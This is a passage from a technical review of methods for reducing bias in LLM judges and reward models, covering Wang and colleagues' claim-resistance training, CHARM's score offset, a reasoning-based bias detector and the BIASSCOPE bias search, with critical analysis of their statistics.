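Wang and colleagues conclude that the resistance transfers to expert claims and distracting remarks, but not to position. The gaps support a weaker conclusion. Accuracy without any cue rose from 77.0% to 84.4%, which also raises the other accuracy figures, and the gap for expert claims did not shrink. With 432 test questions, changes of three to five points in a gap, including the change for majority claims, could be due to chance.

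The large improvement with irrelevant remarks is also doubtful. The untrained model's four results for this cue are almost identical on the validation and test sets, which contain different questions, so one set of figures may have been copied by mistake. On MedQA, a separate set of medical questions, the untrained model already kept 96.2% of its answers when a remark appeared, and training raised this to 96.5%.

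The clearest result is that balancing the training claims matters. When Wang and colleagues trained only on claims that supported the wrong answer, the model kept its verdict under false claims 84.2% of the time, up from 63.6%. Under true claims, it kept its verdict only 71.2% of the time, down from 90.4%, because it had learned to oppose the majority. Balanced training gave 80.0% under false claims and 89.7% under true claims, keeping most of the gain with almost none of the loss.

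The researchers also tested the effect of adding true expert claims. These raised the untrained model's accuracy by 7.3 points and the trained model's by 12.7, so the trained model does not reject all authority. But expert claims still affect its answers, whereas the paper defines an independent model as one that gives the same answers with or without the claim.

Imitation training worked poorly here compared with reinforcement learning. In 50 sampled rationales, a model trained to imitate unbiased reasoning used phrases about thinking independently 89% of the time but drew on subject knowledge only 12% of the time. A judge's statement that it will ignore a cue is therefore weak evidence that it does.

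All of these tests use questions with a known answer. The design would suit author labels because a program can swap them freely, but Wang and colleagues did not test author labels or open-ended answers.

### Shifting one model's scores to match human votes

Zhu and colleagues correct for authorship directly, without listing any stylistic features. Their method, CHARM, applies to scalar reward models. They take a model that the reward model overvalues, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, and a reference model, GPT-4o-mini, and have both answer the same 20,000 prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a single offset $\Delta$ is then added to every score of the Gemma model. They choose $\Delta$ so that the average predicted win rate comes as close as possible to the one that Chatbot Arena ratings imply:

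$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i^{O} + \Delta - s_i^{R}\big) \approx P(O)$$

Here $s_i^O$ and $s_i^R$ are the scores of the overvalued and the reference model on prompt $i$.

Suppose the Gemma model's scores on four prompts differ from the reference model's by +3, +2, +1 and −1. The average predicted win rate is 71%, while the Arena ratings imply 42%. Adding an offset of −1.8 to each difference gives +1.2, +0.2, −0.8 and −2.8, which lowers the average to 42%. The Gemma model's answer to the third prompt now loses instead of winning. Zhu and colleagues relabel the pairs this way and fine-tune the reward model on the new labels.

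The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench's conversation section ("chat") and on its hard comparisons, before and after.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 68.7% → 73.9% | 47.5% → 49.3% |
| FsfairX | 62.5% → 64.5% | 44.9% → 45.4% |
| GRM | 63.6% → 66.2% | 49.6% → 48.3% |
| Mistral | 60.8% → 63.2% | 37.5% → 36.3% |
| BTRM | 60.0% → 60.2% | 37.1% → 34.8% |

Skywork's gain of 5.2 points on chat is the largest. Fine-tuning it on the same pairs without the offset raised the score only to 68.9%, so the relabelling accounts for the rest of the gain. Zhu and colleagues also argue that CHARM makes reward models more robust to style, but the hard score fell for three of the five models and stayed below 50% for all five. Bringing a reward model closer to human votes on which of two models is better did not reliably stop it from favouring an attractive style.

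The training labels changed more. The offset cut the ratio of emojis in preferred answers to emojis in rejected ones from 2.38 to 0.61, and the same ratio for bold text from 1.25 to 0.87. These ratios don't measure the retrained model's verdicts.

The offset alone could produce a ratio below 1, even without over-correction. If nearly all the emojis were in the Gemma model's answers, and those answers won 42% of the time, the ratio would be about $0.42/0.58 \approx 0.72$ even if emojis had no effect on quality. Still, a reward model trained on these labels can lower its loss by giving answers with emojis lower scores, whichever model wrote them. Preferred answers were slightly longer both before and after the offset (1.05 and 1.06) and had slightly more exclamation marks (1.17 and 1.21), so the offset did not reduce either tendency.

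Another drawback of using one offset for a whole model is that it lowers the score of every answer by the Gemma model, good or bad. When the researchers fitted a separate offset for each of six kinds of request, Skywork's average on RM-Bench rose to 72.3%, compared with 71.4% for a single offset.

Some evidence suggests that the correction helps in training. Zhu and colleagues used Skywork's labels to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the model scored 72.3% with the original labels and 74.5% with the calibrated ones. A developer could also use the relabelled pairs to train a generative judge with GRPO, but these experiments don't show whether that would work.

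### Correcting the verdict instead of the judge

Some judges can't be retrained because the company that owns the model doesn't release its weights. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues leave the judge unchanged and add a second model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector.

1. The judge gives its verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict and the name of the judge. It writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased.
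3. If it finds no bias, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the judge reads the analysis and decides again.
4. The exchange repeats until the detector is satisfied or reaches a set limit.

To train the detector, Yang and colleagues built pairs of datasets for four biases: length, position, majority claims and emotional tone. A verdict counts as biased if the judge was right on the original version and wrong on the altered one. A teacher model explained each case, and the detector learned from the 1,670 explanations with the right conclusion.

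An eight-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by 18.5 points on average, but the gain varied widely by type of bias. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2% on the length test, from 51.8% to 58.8% with majority claims and from 82.4% to 85.2% with emotional tone. On the position test, its accuracy hardly changed, but the share of cases it judged correctly in both orders rose from 54.4% to 61.0%.

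The length test is an extreme case, pairing a bare correct number, two tokens long, with a wrong maths solution averaging 139 tokens. A detector could do well by always recommending the short answer, so the researchers also built a test in which the long answer was always correct. A detector trained on explanations still did well on this second test, but one trained only on yes-or-no labels scored zero, which is an extreme case of over-correction.

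Llama-3.1-8B's results suggest that the gains also came from the detector supplying the solution. With the detector's help, the model chose the correct short answer in 92.0% of altered pairs, up from 20.2%. But it was right on both the altered and the original version of a pair only 44.0% of the time, so it was right on at most 52% of the originals, where the two answers were of similar length. A judge that weak at checking maths probably took the solution from the detector's analysis, which is useful but would not help with open-ended answers.

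### Biases that are not on the list

A remedy that targets four or twelve biases may leave others in place. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for more. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the rejected answers in RewardBench to display seven known biases, and the judge under study compares the pairs and explains its choices. When the judge errs, it has to explain its faulty reasoning further. The teacher then looks for new biases in these explanations and merges duplicates.

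To test each candidate, the teacher rewrites all the rejected answers in JudgeBench to display the new feature, and the program keeps the candidate if the judge makes more errors than before. After up to four rounds, the search had confirmed between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly.

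The bias counts are probably too high, because a single extra mistake across the 620 test pairs is enough to confirm a bias. About half of all harmless features would pass this test by luck. The average effects are harder to explain by chance. Qwen3-8B without reasoning had the fewest biases, and its error rate rose by an average of 5.8 points, from 36.9% to 42.7%. If rewriting changed a fifth of its verdicts at random, keeping only the features that seemed harmful would produce an average rise of about 1.4 points.

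Length explains some of the effect. On RewardBench, the rewritten answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the answers back to about their original length, the error rate was 27.9%. Cutting also removes the end of an answer, which makes it look worse, so the true effect of the other features lies between these two increases. Many of the "new" biases may partly be the old preference for longer text.

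Lai and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, from ten biases found in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o misjudged 74.7% of its pairs. This rate is a poor estimate of its error rate in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains only pairs that another model had misjudged in both orders. But the result does show that biases found in a small judge can affect a much larger one.

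None of the seven judges had been through bias training, and none reasoned at length, so the search is indirect evidence about judges that have had such training. The other remedies provide more direct evidence. Training on majority claims left position bias as strong as before, and CHARM's labels reversed the preference for emojis but not the preference for exclamation marks. Running the search on a judge before and after bias training would show how many unlisted biases remain and whether the training created any.

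Training on the discovered biases brought small gains overall. Lai and colleagues rewrote rejected answers in a public preference dataset to show these biases, then trained two judges on the rewritten data. On RewardBench, Mistral-7B's errors fell from 14.3% to 13.3% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 21.5% to 20.3%. But on the safety questions, errors rose from 13.6% to 20.2% for Mistral and from 13.5% to 15.4% for Llama. Training on the unaltered dataset raised safety errors even more, so the rewritten answers did not cause the increase, but they did not undo it either.

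### When style is part of quality

Each of these methods requires knowing which answer is better apart from its style. For a maths problem, we can check which answer is correct, but for the boiler email somebody has to decide which is better, and style may already influence that decision.

The checks in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* show how this can go wrong. In one case, a user wrote "I want to argue with you", and the rewritten answer was a well-organised guide to debating, with headings. GPT-4o judged it better than the original preferred answer, so the researchers discarded the pair. Discarding such pairs keeps the labels correct, but removes from the bias pairs every case where the more elaborate answer deserves to win. The instructions likewise told human annotators not to prefer an answer because of the added feature. The judge can therefore learn only from the ordinary pairs that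 an extra paragraph or a list is sometimes worth having.

Balancing the data does not by itself stop a judge from favouring style. Suppose labellers choose a draft with headings 70% of the time when the content is equally good, and a developer selects pairs so that drafts with headings win half the time. Headings alone then don't predict the winner. But because labellers prefer headings, the drafts with headings can lose that often only if their content is weaker on average. Among pairs with equal content, drafts with headings still win 70% of the time, so a judge that weighs the content can still earn reward by favouring headings.

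In a better procedure, labellers would first compare two plain drafts. A program would then add headings to one of them at random and leave the label unchanged. Headings would then not predict the label at any level of quality, which is the condition Wang and colleagues create with their invented claims.

That procedure teaches the judge to give headings no weight, which may also be wrong. Headings would look odd in a short email to a landlord but would help in a page of instructions for bleeding a radiator. In Soumik's small test, people chose the markdown version of the same content 57% of the time, so a judge that chose it half the time would give formatting slightly less weight than they did. The developer could instead collect votes on plain and formatted versions for each kind of request and train the judge to match how often voters chose each. The judge would learn the voters' preference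 for headings, and the developer would still have to decide whether that preference is part of quality or a bias to remove.
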